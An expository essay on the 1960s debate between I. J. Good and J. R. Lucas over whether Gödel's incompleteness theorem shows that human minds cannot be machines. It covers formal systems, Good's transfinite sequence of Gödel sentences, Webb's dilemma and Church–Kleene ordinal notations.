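# I. J. Good against J. R. Lucas on Gödel's theorem and machine minds

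## Gödel's theorem and Lucas's argument of 1961

Mechanism, in the philosophy of mind, is the view that some machine could fully represent a human mind. In 1961 the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas argued that Gödel's theorem refutes it. Kurt Gödel had shown thirty years earlier that any consistent system of rules for proving statements of arithmetic that can handle addition and multiplication leaves some true statement unproved. Lucas held that a human being can recognise that this statement is true, while a machine that works by those rules cannot prove it. The statistician I. J. Good replied in the *British Journal for the Philosophy of Science* in 1967, Lucas answered in 1968, and Good ended the exchange in 1969 with a two-page note titled "Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring".

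Lucas (1929–2020) began studying mathematics at Oxford, then switched to classics and philosophy, and became a permanent Fellow of Merton College in 1960. His interest in machines came from an interest in free will. *John Lucas* (Swinburne, 2022) explains that he believed people can be responsible for their actions only if prior causes do not fully determine them, and that he wanted to use Gödel's theorem to refute mechanism. The idea went back to his schooldays. In *An Interview with John Randolph Lucas* (Giolito, 2003), he recalled telling a boy who believed only in material causes that, by arguing for this at all, the boy showed that he believed in the power of reason.

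Good (1916–2009) took a Cambridge doctorate in mathematics in 1941 and went that May to Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre, where he worked at first under Alan Turing. MacTutor's *Irving John Good* quotes him recalling that he and Turing discussed the possibility of machine intelligence there. In 1965 he published a paper on an "ultraintelligent machine" that would far surpass any human being at every intellectual activity. The curriculum vitae on file at Virginia Tech (2004) places him at Trinity College, Oxford, from 1964 to 1967, so he and Lucas worked in the same city in the years before Good's first reply.

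### Formal systems and the programs that list their theorems

A formal system consists of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference, which allow one statement to be derived from others. A program must be able to check whether a statement is an axiom and whether a step obeys a rule. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. A theorem is the last statement of a proof. Peano arithmetic, the standard system for the whole numbers, has a few axioms about counting, addition and multiplication, plus an axiom of mathematical induction for every property that its language can express. It therefore has infinitely many axioms, but a program can still check whether a statement is one of them.

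Because a program can check proofs, it can also list theorems. It goes through all finite sequences of symbols, shortest first, tests whether each one is a proof, and prints the last line of each proof. Every theorem eventually appears. Listing theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given statement is a theorem, because a statement that has not yet appeared may appear later or never. For systems with enough arithmetic, no program can determine which in every case.

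Lucas needed the connection in the opposite direction, from machine to system. If a machine prints statements of arithmetic, the information it starts with can be written as axioms and the operations it can perform as rules of inference. The record of any run then has the form of a proof, and every statement the machine can print is a theorem of the corresponding system.

A formal system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language, true or false. Suppose it proves both A and not-A, and let B be any statement. From A it can prove "A or B", and from that together with not-A it can prove B. Consistency does not guarantee truth, because a system can have a false axiom and still never contradict itself.

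### Gödel's two theorems

Gödel published his incompleteness theorems in 1931. The first concerns any consistent formal system, here called F, that contains a modest amount of arithmetic. F must include both addition and multiplication, because the arithmetic of addition alone has a complete system of axioms.

Gödel's first move was to give every statement and every proof a code number. The claim that a certain number codes a proof of a certain statement then becomes a claim about numbers, and F can verify it or refute it by calculation. The next step was to construct a statement G, now known as the Gödel sentence of F, for which F proves the following equivalence:

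G is true if and only if no number codes a proof of G in F.

Informally, G amounts to "I am not provable in this system". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* warns against taking that reading too seriously, because the construction guarantees only that G is true if and only if it is not provable in the system. This equivalence is enough for the argument.

If F proved G, some number would code the proof. F could prove that this number codes a proof of G, and therefore that a proof of G exists. By the equivalence, F could then also prove not-G, so it would be inconsistent. So if F is consistent, it cannot prove G. In that case no number codes a proof of G, which is the condition under which G is true, so G is true.

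In the full theorem, F cannot prove not-G either. This half requires either an assumption slightly stronger than consistency or, in place of G, a modified sentence that J. Barkley Rosser devised in 1936. Lucas's argument does not need it.

The result holds only if F is consistent, because an inconsistent F would prove every sentence, including G. The result is also relative to F. Adding G to the axioms gives a larger system in which G has a one-line proof, but the larger system, if consistent, has a new Gödel sentence. The construction is mechanical, so a program that receives a specification of F can write out G.

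The second incompleteness theorem is that such a system, if it is consistent, cannot prove its own consistency. It follows from the first because F can reproduce the reasoning just given and prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove that F is consistent, it could prove G in one more step, but F cannot prove G if it is consistent.

### Turing's reply of 1950

Others had used these results against machines before Lucas. The logician Emil Post drew a similar conclusion from his unpublished work of the early 1920s, and wrote in 1941 that once someone builds a logic machine "we could prove a theorem it does not prove". Copeland's *The Mathematical Objection* (2008) traces the idea through Turing's papers. Turing's 1948 report contains the argument, with the condition that the machine must never give a wrong answer.

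Turing's best-known treatment is in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950), which lists "The Mathematical Objection" among the arguments against thinking machines. He preferred a result of his own to Gödel's because it deals with computers directly. In his example, a machine that answers yes-or-no questions is given a description of another machine and asked whether that machine will ever answer "Yes" to anything. For a suitably chosen description, the first machine must either answer wrongly or fail to answer.

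This could happen if the second machine works out what the first will reply to that question and then does the opposite. If the first machine replies "No", the second answers "Yes" to every question. If the first replies "Yes", the second answers "No" to every question. If the first never replies, the second stays silent too, so the correct answer is "No", which the first machine never gives.

Turing accepted the mathematics but denied that it separates people from machines. His "short answer" was that people had asserted, without proof, that the human intellect is free of such limits. He didn't think this settled the matter, so he also considered the feeling of superiority people get from watching a machine fail. He said the feeling is genuine, but people get too many questions wrong themselves to make much of it. They also triumph over only one machine at a time. There may be people cleverer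 than any given machine, and then other machines cleverer still.

### The argument in steps

Lucas read *Minds, Machines and Gödel* to the Oxford Philosophical Society on 30 October 1959, and the journal *Philosophy* published it in 1961. He knew Turing's discussion and meant to answer it. He said that many mathematical logicians had confessed to similar thoughts but would not commit themselves until someone had set out the whole argument and met the objections.

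1. A machine is a concrete instance of a formal system.
2. A machine that models a human mind must be able to produce truths of arithmetic, because human minds can.
3. If that machine is consistent, its formal system has a Gödel sentence, which the machine cannot produce as true.
4. **We can see** that this sentence is true.
5. The machine therefore fails to do something that a mind can do, and is not an adequate model of the mind.
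6. The same holds for **every machine**, so mechanism is false.

Lucas denied only that a single machine could imitate all mental behaviour. He allowed that a machine might imitate any particular piece of it, and he expected machines to outdo people in many things, including arithmetic. One failure by the machine is enough for his argument, even on a question that he himself called niggling and trivial, because a complete model of the mind must leave nothing out.

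Lucas defended the first step by arguing that a machine has a finite number of parts, and therefore a definite stock of starting assumptions and types of operation, which someone with enough paper could write down. He also allowed for a machine whose next move depended on chance, such as the number of radium atoms that had decayed in the last half-minute, provided that the move was a permitted one. The formal system would still cover everything the machine might print.

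Turing had suggested that machines might change in kind above a certain level of complexity, as a nuclear pile does above its critical size. Lucas did not rule this out. If a device became so complex that nobody could explain its operation by the operation of its parts, he would say that its builder had created a mind, even if it was made of valves and relays. This protects the first step largely by definition. It also means that Lucas is arguing only against people who believe that a machine's thinking would consist in following fixed rules, and not against those who believe only that hardware could one day think.

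### "We can see"

In support of the fourth step, Lucas wrote that any rational being could follow Gödel's argument and become convinced that the Gödel sentence is true. But the argument shows only that the sentence is true if the system is consistent. The machine can prove this conditional too, since it is a theorem of the machine's own system. To do more than the machine, a person must establish that the sentence itself is true, which requires knowing that the system is consistent.

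Turing's short answer bears on this point, because the human ability in question is the one he thought people had asserted without proof. Lucas saw the gap, and later in the same paper he argued that we may take a mind, and hence any serious model of it, to be consistent. His reasons for this became the most contested part of his case. Lucas never gave up the step, and when Giolito suggested that we can at most suppose the sentence to be true, Lucas replied that we can and do recognise its truth, and that the second theorem rules out only a formal proof.

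### "Every machine"

Lucas had a good answer to Turing's remark that nobody triumphs over all machines at once. His argument requires that for each machine there be some sentence that defeats it, and the sentence may differ from one machine to the next. He compared this to the whole numbers, where every number has a greater one though no number is greater than all of them. Turing was right that a second machine could print the sentence that defeated the first, but that does not show that the first machine was an adequate model of a mind.

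Lucas therefore described the dispute as a game in which the mechanist first proposes a definite machine as a model of the mind, and Lucas then looks for something the mind can do that the machine cannot. The mechanist may revise the machine, but to win he has to specify one model and stick to it. In *The Gödelian Argument*, a talk he gave in 1996 and later published, Lucas (2003) called this a "schema of disproof", to be adapted to whatever machine the mechanist proposes. He also recalled that at the reading in 1959 Michael Dummett, another Oxford philosopher, had suggested that Lucas could call on all the mathematicians in the world for help if the machine was too complicated for him to work out its Gödel sentence.

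A winning strategy in this game does not establish the sixth step. Swinburne accepts that Lucas's exchange with the mechanist shows there is no program that we can know generates everything some human being can know. But such a program might exist without our being able to identify it. The game rules out only machines that someone proposes and vouches for, whereas mechanism as Lucas defined it would be true even if nobody ever found the right machine.

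The demand that the mechanist stick to one machine is also open to question. Copeland finds in Turing's writings the idea that a mind corresponds to different machines as it develops and acquires new methods of proof. If so, Lucas could defeat the machine that represents a mathematician today without showing that the mathematician was ever anything other than a machine. Lucas could answer that if a fixed rule governs the change from each stage to the next, the rule and the stages together form one larger machine with its own Gödel sentence. This answer does not cover a mind whose changes depend on what it learns from outside, unless the model also includes the source of those lessons.

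Lucas considered a machine that improves itself by a fixed rule, constructing its own Gödel sentences and adding them to its axioms. He thought a mind could outdo this machine too, but Good disputed this in his 1967 reply.

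## Good's reply of 1967 and Lucas's rejoinder of 1968

Good first answered Lucas in "Logic of Man and Machine", a 1965 article in *New Scientist*. Toon (2016), in *Can machines become more intelligent than man?*, describes it as a response to the common view that a machine could never be as intelligent as a person. Good argued that human intelligence also has limits, and that people could eventually build a machine to match or exceed it.

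The article contained an error, which Alan L. Tritter pointed out. Good had assumed that finite internal storage would stop a computer, and likewise a person, from reaching some of the infinite ordinals, which are numbers for positions in a sequence that continues past all the whole numbers. He corrected this two years later in a four-page note, *Human and Machine Logic* (1967), by citing a 1956 proof by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon's proof showed that a universal Turing machine, which can run any program written on its tape, needs only one binary digit of internal storage if the tape is unlimited and the machine has enough different symbols to write on it. Good remarked that such a computer would be "intolerably slow", but its speed does not affect what it could do in principle.

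The correction removed a limit that Good had placed on both computers and people, so he now needed another reason to think that a program could keep up with a person. He admitted that he had expected to find a loophole in Lucas's argument before he could explain one satisfactorily. He felt that metaphysical arguments can sometimes prove mathematical results, but that mathematics cannot prove metaphysical ones.

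### From F₀ to F_ω

Good defined a formal system as a finite set of axioms and a finite set of rules. Peano arithmetic fits this definition despite its infinitely many induction axioms, because a single rule can generate them all from one pattern. Good treated the mechanical construction of Gödel sentences as a program. Let C be this program and F₀ be Peano arithmetic. C prints the Gödel sentence G₀ when applied to F₀.

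Good explained how a statement could be true without being provable. A single statement can sum up infinitely many simpler ones, each with its own proof, while no finite proof covers them all. For example, F₀ can prove by calculation that 0 does not code a proof of G₀, that 1 does not, and so on for any particular number, but it cannot prove G₀, the general statement that no number does. Good's own examples of statements that might be true but unprovable were Fermat's Last Theorem and Riemann's hypothesis, both unproved at the time.

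Adding G₀ to the axioms of F₀ gives a new system, F₁. C can now operate on F₁, and it prints a different sentence, G₁, because the question is now whether any number codes a proof in F₁. The process continues in the same way:

F₁ = F₀ + G₀

F₂ = F₁ + G₁

F₃ = F₂ + G₂

Turing had studied a closely related sequence in his doctoral thesis. *Slow and Ordinary Provability for Peano Arithmetic* (2016) describes a version in which each new axiom is the statement that the system so far is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, each system is then strictly stronger than the one before.

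One of Good's remarks about this process is slightly wrong. He wrote that a consistent system remains consistent when its Gödel sentence is added to the axioms. A counterexample is Peano arithmetic plus the false axiom "Peano arithmetic is inconsistent". If Peano arithmetic is consistent, so is this system, because Peano arithmetic cannot refute the new axiom. But the system proves that it is itself inconsistent, and therefore that it proves everything, including its own Gödel sentence. It thus proves the negation of that sentence, so adding the sentence would produce a contradiction. This problem does not arise if the axioms of F₀ are true, as mathematicians ordinarily take those of Peano arithmetic to be. G₀ is then true as well, so all the axioms of F₁ are true, and the same reasoning applies at every later step.

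Good's next move was to combine the whole sequence in one program. The program cannot list all the theorems of F₀ and then turn to F₁, because the first list never ends. It can, however, work in rounds:

1. Print the first theorem of F₀.
2. Print the second theorem of F₀ and the first of F₁.
3. Print the third theorem of F₀, the second of F₁ and the first of F₂.

Each round is finite, and every theorem of every system in the sequence eventually appears. The program runs C whenever it needs the next Gödel sentence. Good called the method triangularisation and named both the resulting program and the system it represents F_ω. The Greek letter ω (omega) stands for the first ordinal after all the whole numbers.

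Good pointed out that F_ω has a finite specification despite its infinitely many added axioms, so a machine could still embody it. The specification consists of the axioms of F₀ and a finite number of rules for generating the Gödel sentences. A program can also check proofs in F_ω. If a proof uses G₁₇, the program generates G₁₇ and compares it with the formula in the proof. Since a proof has finitely many lines, it uses only finitely many of the added axioms, so it is already a proof in one of the systems F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on. Therefore, if none of these systems contains a contradiction, neither does F_ω.

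Gödel's theorem therefore applies to F_ω. C produces a sentence G_ω, which differs from G₀, G₁, G₂ and the rest because F_ω proves all of those. Adding G_ω gives the system F_ω+1. *On the hierarchy of natural theories* (2021) notes that the consistency of F_ω becomes a statement of arithmetic only after someone chooses one of the many ways of presenting F_ω. Good's combined program supplies one such presentation.

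### Counting past the whole numbers

The subscripts now follow the ordinals, which begin like this:

0, 1, 2, …, ω, ω+1, ω+2, …, ω·2, ω·2+1, …, ω·3, …, ω², …, ω^ω, …

Most ordinals in this list come directly after another, as ω+1 comes after ω. Limit ordinals, such as ω, ω·2 and ω², have infinitely many ordinals before them but no immediate predecessor. Good illustrated the series with a line of gods, all called Zeus, in which asking who made one always leads to another.

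At an ordinal with an immediate predecessor, C adds one more Gödel sentence to the system. At a limit ordinal, a program combines all the earlier systems, as F_ω combines the ones with whole-number subscripts. According to *A non-expert view on Turing machines, Proof Verifiers, and Mental reasoning* (2010), one can write the program for a limit ordinal as long as one can explicitly list the programs that come before it. This is easy for ω·2, because the programs are those for F_ω, F_ω+1, F_ω+2 and so on. For much larger ordinals, finding such a list becomes a problem in itself.

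Good recognised that, to carry the construction up to a given ordinal, a program needs a way to represent that ordinal and all the smaller ones by whole numbers. The version of his note that the journal *Etica & Politica* put online in 2003 reads "There is a known complete process for doing this", but the word "no" seems to have dropped out before "known". Good then says that transfinite counting is "thus" naturally described as creative, which makes sense only if nobody has a complete process. The online version has also lost its subscripts and Greek letters, so readers have to restore symbols such as F_ω from context.

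Good denied that this creativity was evidence against machines. He believed a sufficiently well-written program could go as far in transfinite counting as any person could. He offered no proof, though by 1967 he thought the mentalist, his word for someone who believes minds can do what machines cannot, should argue from transfinite counting instead of Gödel's theorem.

### A "hollow" victory

Good imagined a person and a computer playing a game of one-upmanship. If the computer runs Fₙ, the person can print Gₙ, which the computer will never print if Fₙ is consistent. The person wins at every stage, but Good called the victory "a hollow one", since a second computer running C could print the same sentence and replace the person. Even the original computer, with a better program, could print G₀, G₁, G₂ and so on.

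His other conclusion was more general. Suppose the mentalist objects that a person could always improve on whatever program the computer is running. If he describes how to make the improvement, Good replied, someone can program that too. If he does not, he has not made a case. (The online version of Lucas's rejoinder misquotes this last sentence by dropping the "not" from "does not give such a description", which reverses its meaning.)

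Much depends here on what counts as a description. "Add every truth of arithmetic that the system fails to prove" describes an improvement, but no program could carry it out, because Gödel's first theorem implies that no program can list exactly the truths of arithmetic. Good was asking for an account of how to make the improvement. If that means instructions that a person could follow step by step, nearly all logicians would agree with him that a program could follow them too. This principle is known as Church's thesis, after the logician Alonzo Church.

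The other half of Good's reply only places the burden of proof on the mentalist. If a person cannot explain how he improves on a program, Good has no reason to believe in a special mental power, but the lack of an explanation is not a reason to believe in mechanism. Good's support for mechanism was modest. He wrote that the only reason he knew for thinking creative thought could not be mechanised was the weak one that it had not yet been done.

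Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, lists Good among the first to use the mechanical character of C against Lucas, along with the philosopher Paul Benacerraf, who made the same observation in 1967. Lucas had raised the objection himself in 1961. The self-improving machine he considered then, equipped with a "Gödelizing operator", is in effect Good's F_ω. Lucas replied that a machine with the operator is a different machine from one without it, and has a Gödel sentence of its own. He argued that the infinitely many added axioms must come from some finite rule, and that a mind can take that rule into account when it looks for the new sentence.

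The mathematics behind this reply is correct. In the notes to *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, Lucas cited Gödel's 1934 Princeton lectures and a 1936 paper by Rosser. Together these show that Gödel's result still holds when a system gains infinitely many new axioms, provided that a program can list them and the system remains consistent. Good accepted this too, since he used it to get from F_ω to F_ω+1, but he and Lucas disagreed about what it implied for minds.

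### Equality with one machine

Lucas's answer of 1968, *Human and Machine Logic: A Rejoinder*, fills less than two pages. He protested that Good had him playing a game of one-upmanship, which would end in a draw because the person can always beat a particular machine and the mechanist can always produce another machine that passes the test. Lucas had instead proposed a matching game, to decide whether one specified machine is equal in intellectual powers to one particular person. He joked that Good seemed to take the mentalist for "a sort of Balliol man", after the Oxford college whose members had a reputation for effortless superiority.

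On this understanding of the game, Good's second computer is irrelevant, as Lucas had already argued against Turing. If the mechanist switches to it, he makes a new claim about a machine with its own Gödel sentence.

Lucas also did not accept that every mental power must be describable in computer language, though he did not argue the point. He thought that even if Good were right, this would count against only one form of mentalism and would not establish mechanism. On the ordinals, he said that his original paper had taken the argument as far as ω, and that Good had gone on to ω+1 and was ready to go much further, but "the principle remains the same".

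This was a fair reply to the charge that the victory is hollow. It also explains why Good went too far when he said that the existence of a machine for carrying out C "essentially" refutes the argument, since a machine that prints G₀ is not F₀, and the same holds for G_ω and F_ω.

### The "schema of refutation"

Lucas called his argument a "schema of refutation", much as he would later call it a "schema of disproof". For a given person P, its claim is this:

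For every machine M that a mechanist proposes as equal to P, there is a sentence S that P can establish but M cannot print.

If this is true, none of the machines on offer is equal to P. Good's point about the second computer has a different form:

For every such machine M and sentence S, there is another machine that can print S.

The two statements are compatible. The mechanist needs a machine that can print everything P can establish, and the second statement does not supply one.

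Suppose a mathematician is rightly confident that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, and a mechanist says that F_ω matches her in arithmetic. She can reason that G₀ is true, that F₁ therefore has only true axioms, and that the same goes for every Fₙ. Every theorem of F_ω is a theorem of some Fₙ, so F_ω is consistent and G_ω is true. F_ω does not print G_ω, so it does not match her. The mechanist then offers F_ω+1, which does print G_ω, and she repeats the last steps of her reasoning to establish the next Gödel sentence.

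Good and Lucas were measuring slightly different performances. Good compared what a person and a computer can print, and said that his argument did not depend on whether machines can believe anything. Lucas required the person to see that the sentence is true. Printing has the advantage that both sides can be tested on it. *Meeting on Neutral Ground*, a later paper on contests between people and machines, argues that such a contest needs a neutral criterion of success, since otherwise it assumes what it is meant to settle, but that a neutral criterion hides what is most essentially human. Lucas faced a problem of this kind. If printing the sentence is enough, a computer running C can do it too. If the person must also understand why the sentence is true, Lucas has to show that this understanding lets the person establish something that the machine under test cannot print.

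The ability to construct Gödel sentences does not show that P is different from every machine. Given the specification of any machine, a computer running C will print a Gödel sentence for it. If this were enough to make something different from every machine, the computer would be different from every machine, including itself. So P must also be able to establish that the sentence is true, which requires her to know that the machine is consistent. The philosopher Judson Webb later made a similar argument against relying on construction alone, in a passage that Lucas quoted when he returned to the subject.

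In the example, the mathematician knew that F_ω was consistent because it grew out of Peano arithmetic by steps she could follow. Lucas needs her to know the same about every machine that could be a model of her. He thought he had shown this, arguing that if the mentalist can refute any specified machine, he can refute them all. The inference is good if "any" means an arbitrary machine, about which we assume nothing beyond what the argument uses, but poor if the evidence consists of F₀, F₁, F_ω and the other machines that had come up so far, whose consistency she could recognise from how they were built. A mechanist might instead offer a long program whose consistency she cannot judge from its origin, or a system far along in the transfinite sequence, at an ordinal that she cannot recognise as an ordinal from the program's description.

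In *Minds, Machines and Gödel: A Retrospect*, the text of a 1990 lecture, Lucas (2003) divided his case into a "hard negative argument" that refutes the particular machine a mechanist puts forward, and a "hand-waving positive argument" that some such refutation will always be available. In his 1968 rejoinder he defended the negative argument well. For the positive argument he offered only the step from any specified machine to all machines, which was as unproved as Good's belief that a program could count as far as any person. If some program could count exactly as far as the mathematician, there might be no Gödel sentence that she could use to distinguish herself from it.

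## Good's "red herring" note of 1969 and the replies to it

Good answered the rejoinder in "Gödel's Theorem Is a Red Herring". Virginia Tech's *I.J. Good's Shorter Publications List* (2003) dates the note 1969 and lists brevity among its merits. In Good's view, the theorem distracted from the real question, which, as he had already suggested in 1967, was who could go further in naming transfinite ordinals. He had used the phrase "red herring" in the same journal two years earlier, in "The White Shoe Is a Red Herring", a note on a paradox of scientific confirmation.

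The note's argument against Lucas is known from a passage Lucas quoted in his 1990 lecture. He gave no reference, but his list of critics contains only two works by Good, the notes of 1967 and 1969, and the passage is not in the 1967 note.

### Belief or proof

Lucas had claimed in his rejoinder that he could refute any machine a mechanist specified. In the passage that Lucas quotes, Good replied that Lucas had to prove that he "personally can always make the improvement". Good argued that believing it was not enough, because beliefs rest on probability, and Turing machines "are not supposed to be capable" of judging probabilities. He also argued that no proof is possible, because anyone who had one could use it to design a machine that always makes the improvement.

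The remark about probability is surprising because Good had published a paper called "Could a Machine Make Probability Judgements?" in 1959 and had written in 1967 that he thought machines could act as if they had beliefs. In the remark, he was probably describing the rules of the contest, not the limits of computers. If the machine may print only what follows from its axioms, it is unfair to credit the person with whatever seems likely to him. A computer allowed to guess could also assume that a system is consistent and print its Gödel sentence.

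Good's case against a proof can be spelled out by supposing that Lucas proved he could improve on every consistent machine, and that an engineer turned the proof into a machine with the same ability. If the new machine were consistent, it would have to improve on itself by printing a sentence that it does not print. This is impossible, so Lucas's proof must have contained a mistake. Krajewski later developed reasoning of this kind into a general theorem.

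The weak point is the engineer's step, because a proof that something exists does not always show how to produce it. For example, every program either stops or runs forever, so a complete table of which programs stop exists, but no program can compute it. Lucas might similarly prove that he has an ability without describing how he exercises it, which would leave the engineer with nothing to build. But Lucas never offered such a proof, and it is hard to see what premises it could use that a mechanist would accept.

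### Webb's dilemma

Judson Webb stated the dilemma more sharply in *Mechanism, Mentalism and Metamathematics* (1980), which grew out of a graduate student paper criticising Lucas. Webb had himself made several "abortive attempts" to refute mechanism, and he learned from them that incompleteness arguments can be used for mechanism as well as against it.

Good's argument concerns effective methods, those that someone can carry out by following fixed rules. Lucas can be confident of finding a Gödel sentence for any machine only because Gödel's construction is effective. By Church's thesis, a machine can simulate any effective method. A machine can therefore simulate Lucas as he applies Gödel's argument to one machine after another. If doing this proved that whoever does it is not a machine, it would prove the same of the machine that simulates him.

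So if the anti-mechanist's method is effective, a machine can use it too. If it is not, he loses his reason for being sure that it always works.

Good had asked Lucas to prove a general ability, whereas Webb asks how Lucas uses it. Webb therefore does not need to assume that a proof of the ability would reveal the method. But he does assume that we can be sure of a method only if it is effective, and this is open to question. Mathematicians are confident that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true, though they did not reach that confidence by following a rule. An ineffective method might deserve similar confidence, but Lucas would have to explain why.

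### "Got the hang"

Lucas accepted this task in 1990. He thought that Good and Webb both assumed that an informal argument is invalid unless someone can formalise it. Lucas agreed that a machine could carry out his argument against any particular machine, but he credited the mind with a style of arguing that a person can understand and extend without ever specifying it completely. He admitted that he could not prove to a "hide-bound" mechanist that he would always be able to go on, and claimed only a well-grounded confidence, like that of someone who has "got the hang" of something.

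Lucas compared the mechanist to a phenomenalist, who doubts that anything exists unobserved. A realist cannot produce an unobserved object as evidence, because producing it would mean observing it. Similarly, if Lucas specifies how he outdoes machines, the mechanist programs a machine to do the same, and if he does not, the mechanist refuses to believe him. Lucas called this position "invulnerable but unconvincing".

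The complaint is partly fair. The dilemma does not show that Lucas lacks the ability, and people reasonably believe many things they cannot prove. But Lucas had claimed more than reasonable belief. In 1961 he wrote that Gödel's theorem seemed to him "to prove that Mechanism is false", and in 1968 he described mind and machine as "incontrovertibly unequal". By 1990 he had in effect settled for reasonable belief, which Good considered insufficient.

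Having got the hang of something is also weak evidence that no program can do it. People who have got the hang of a language speak grammatically without being able to state its rules, but rules may still describe how they speak. Even if Lucas can know by introspection that he can go on, he cannot use introspection to rule out a program that would go on in the same way.

Lucas's most careful argument compares the mechanist to a finitist who rejects mathematical induction. The finitist agrees that 0 has some property F, and that whenever a number has F, the next one does too. Lucas concludes that every number has F. He cannot prove this in a way the finitist would accept, but if the finitist denies it for any particular number, say 1,000, Lucas can refute him in 1,000 steps. He thinks he can likewise generalise from his refutations of individual machines, even though the generalisation is not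 effective.

Lucas's comparison with the finitist does not show a person going beyond every machine, because a program can also use induction, which is part of Peano arithmetic. The two cases also differ because the finitist concedes that the step works for every number, which is why Lucas can be sure of the next refutation. No mechanist has conceded that every machine is consistent, so Lucas has to settle that question separately for each machine.

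Lucas ended by conceding that any given argument might be formalised. He claimed only that for each formalisation there are further valid arguments outside it. This position is coherent, but each system in Good's sequence F₀, F₁, F₂ and so on also leaves valid arguments outside it, and a single program can still list the theorems of all these systems. To separate minds from machines, Lucas would have to show that no single program covers everything a person could eventually come to accept.

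### Why no program can name every ordinal

To compare how far people and machines can count, we first need to know what it means to name an ordinal. Alexander, in *Measuring the intelligence of an idealized mechanical knowing agent*, uses computer programs as the names, or notations:

- A program that stops at once without printing anything names 0.
- A program that prints the program for 0 and stops names 1.
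- A program that prints the programs for 0, 1, 2 and so on forever names ω.
- A program that prints the program for ω and stops names ω+1.

A program is a notation if everything it prints is a notation. Such a program names the smallest ordinal greater than all those named by the programs it prints. Alexander builds the notations from the bottom up, so a program that prints only itself is not a notation.

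In the 1930s Alonzo Church and Stephen Kleene showed that no program can name all the ordinals that have notations. The proof is short with Alexander's programs. Suppose a program p prints all the notations and nothing else. Since p prints only notations, p is itself a notation, so it must be one of the programs it prints. But p names an ordinal greater than any named by the programs it prints, so that ordinal would be greater than itself, which is impossible. *AGI and the Knight-Darwin Law* (2020) gives the same proof in one line.

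The argument also shows that any program that prints only genuine notations misses some ordinals that have notations, because the program is itself a notation for an ordinal larger than all those it names. But for any ordinal that has a notation, some program can name every smaller ordinal by running that notation, then the programs it prints, then the programs *they* print, and so on.

The smallest ordinal with no notation is now called the Church–Kleene ordinal. Good mentioned such an ordinal in 1967 and agreed that no counting program could reach it. He made its existence depend on the axiom of choice, a disputed principle of set theory, but its existence follows from ordinary set theory without that axiom.

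### Turing's ordinal logics

Turing had already studied adding axioms along the ordinals in his dissertation, *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals* (1938, published 1939). He started from one system and attached a stronger system to each ordinal notation. He wanted to know whether every problem of a suitable kind could be solved in one of these systems.

For one important class of statements the answer was yes. These are statements that every number has some property that can be checked by calculation. An example is Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ when n is greater than 2. Turing's construction, applied to this theorem, goes roughly as follows:

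1. Write a program, A*, that checks the possible counterexamples one by one. For each case that passes, it prints a notation for the next whole number. If it finds a counterexample, it prints a bogus notation that stands for its own successor.
2. If the theorem is true, A* prints notations for all the whole numbers, so A* is a notation for ω.
3. If the theorem is false, A* is not a notation at all. The system attached to the bogus notation vouches for its own reliability, so by Gödel's argument it is inconsistent, and so is the system attached to A*.
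4. The starting system can prove step 3, so it proves that if the system attached to A* is consistent, Fermat's Last Theorem is true.
5. The next system, at ω+1, has an axiom from which it follows that the system attached to A* is consistent. It therefore proves Fermat's Last Theorem.

Turing said that this completeness theorem was "of no value" for settling such questions. To trust the proof at ω+1, we must know that A* really is a notation for ω, which requires already knowing that Fermat's Last Theorem is true. The extra strength comes from choosing the right notation, not from counting very far, since the construction never goes past ω+1. Different notations for the same ordinal can lead to systems that prove different theorems. Turing showed that with almost any reasonable way of naming ordinals, a complete ordinal logic must depend on the notation in this way.

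Turing used "intuition" to mean the ability to make spontaneous judgements without conscious reasoning, and "ingenuity" to mean the skill of arranging propositions to help intuition. A program can replace ingenuity with a long search through every possible proof. Gödel's theorem had ended the hope of replacing all intuition with a fixed set of rules. His ordinal logics instead confine intuition to one kind of step, recognising that a formula is an ordinal notation, and leave the rest to mechanical calculation.

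Lucas concluded that Turing, like Gödel, believed that the mind's ability to recognise ordinals exceeds any algorithm's, though Turing did not infer that mechanism is false. Lucas read too much into Turing's dissertation. Turing wrote that intuitive judgements are "often, but by no means invariably correct", and he did not say that people can recognise every notation. A program can also make judgements that are often correct. The Church–Kleene result rules out only a program that accepts all the genuine notations and never accepts a false one.

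### Hofstadter and the next ordinal

In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter used the Church–Kleene result against Lucas. As Lucas reports the objection, every method of naming ordinals eventually fails, and going further requires a new creative step. The mind might run out of such steps, and would then fail to show that it differs from some machine.

Lucas replied that this begs the question, because it assumes that minds have the same limits as machines. Gödel had rejected mechanism partly because people can think up new definitions of ordinals. Lucas is right that the Church–Kleene result concerns only programs. But Hofstadter does not need to prove that minds have a limit. Lucas claims he can defeat every machine, so he has to give a reason to think he will never run out of new ideas. He cannot take that reason from Gödel, who never claimed to have an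 argument that refuted mechanism (Wrigley 2019, *Axiomatization and Incompleteness in Arithmetic and Set Theory*).

Lucas also replied that Hofstadter had misunderstood the contest. He argued that the mechanist must find notations for ever larger limit ordinals to build a machine that cannot be beaten. The mind only has to take the machine it is offered and go to the next ordinal, which Lucas called "always an easy, unproblematic step".

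Writing down the next notation is easy, because a program only has to print the previous one. But Turing's construction shows that it can be very hard to know that the resulting Gödel sentence is true. Suppose that at Lucas's lecture in April 1990 a mechanist had proposed the machine attached to A*. To defeat it, Lucas would have had to show that its Gödel sentence was true, which requires knowing that the machine is consistent. By step 4, anyone who knew this could have deduced Fermat's Last Theorem, so the step from ω to ω+1 would have been as hard as proving that theorem, which Andrew Wiles first did a few years later.

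Since Fermat's Last Theorem is true, the machine in this example is a version of Good's F_ω, with Turing's slightly different axioms. A mathematician could tell from Good's construction that the machine was consistent, but she might have no idea whether it was from the description based on A*. Lucas could ask the mechanist to vouch for the machine's consistency, but then her own insight into ordinals would not decide the contest.

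### How far can a person count?

Good's belief that a program could count as far as any person is trivially true of the ordinals that people have named, because a program can print any finite list. The philosopher David Boyer made a similar point in 1983 about everything a person produces in a lifetime. Lucas replied that "when I am dead it will be easy to outwit me", and that the question was what a living person could still do.

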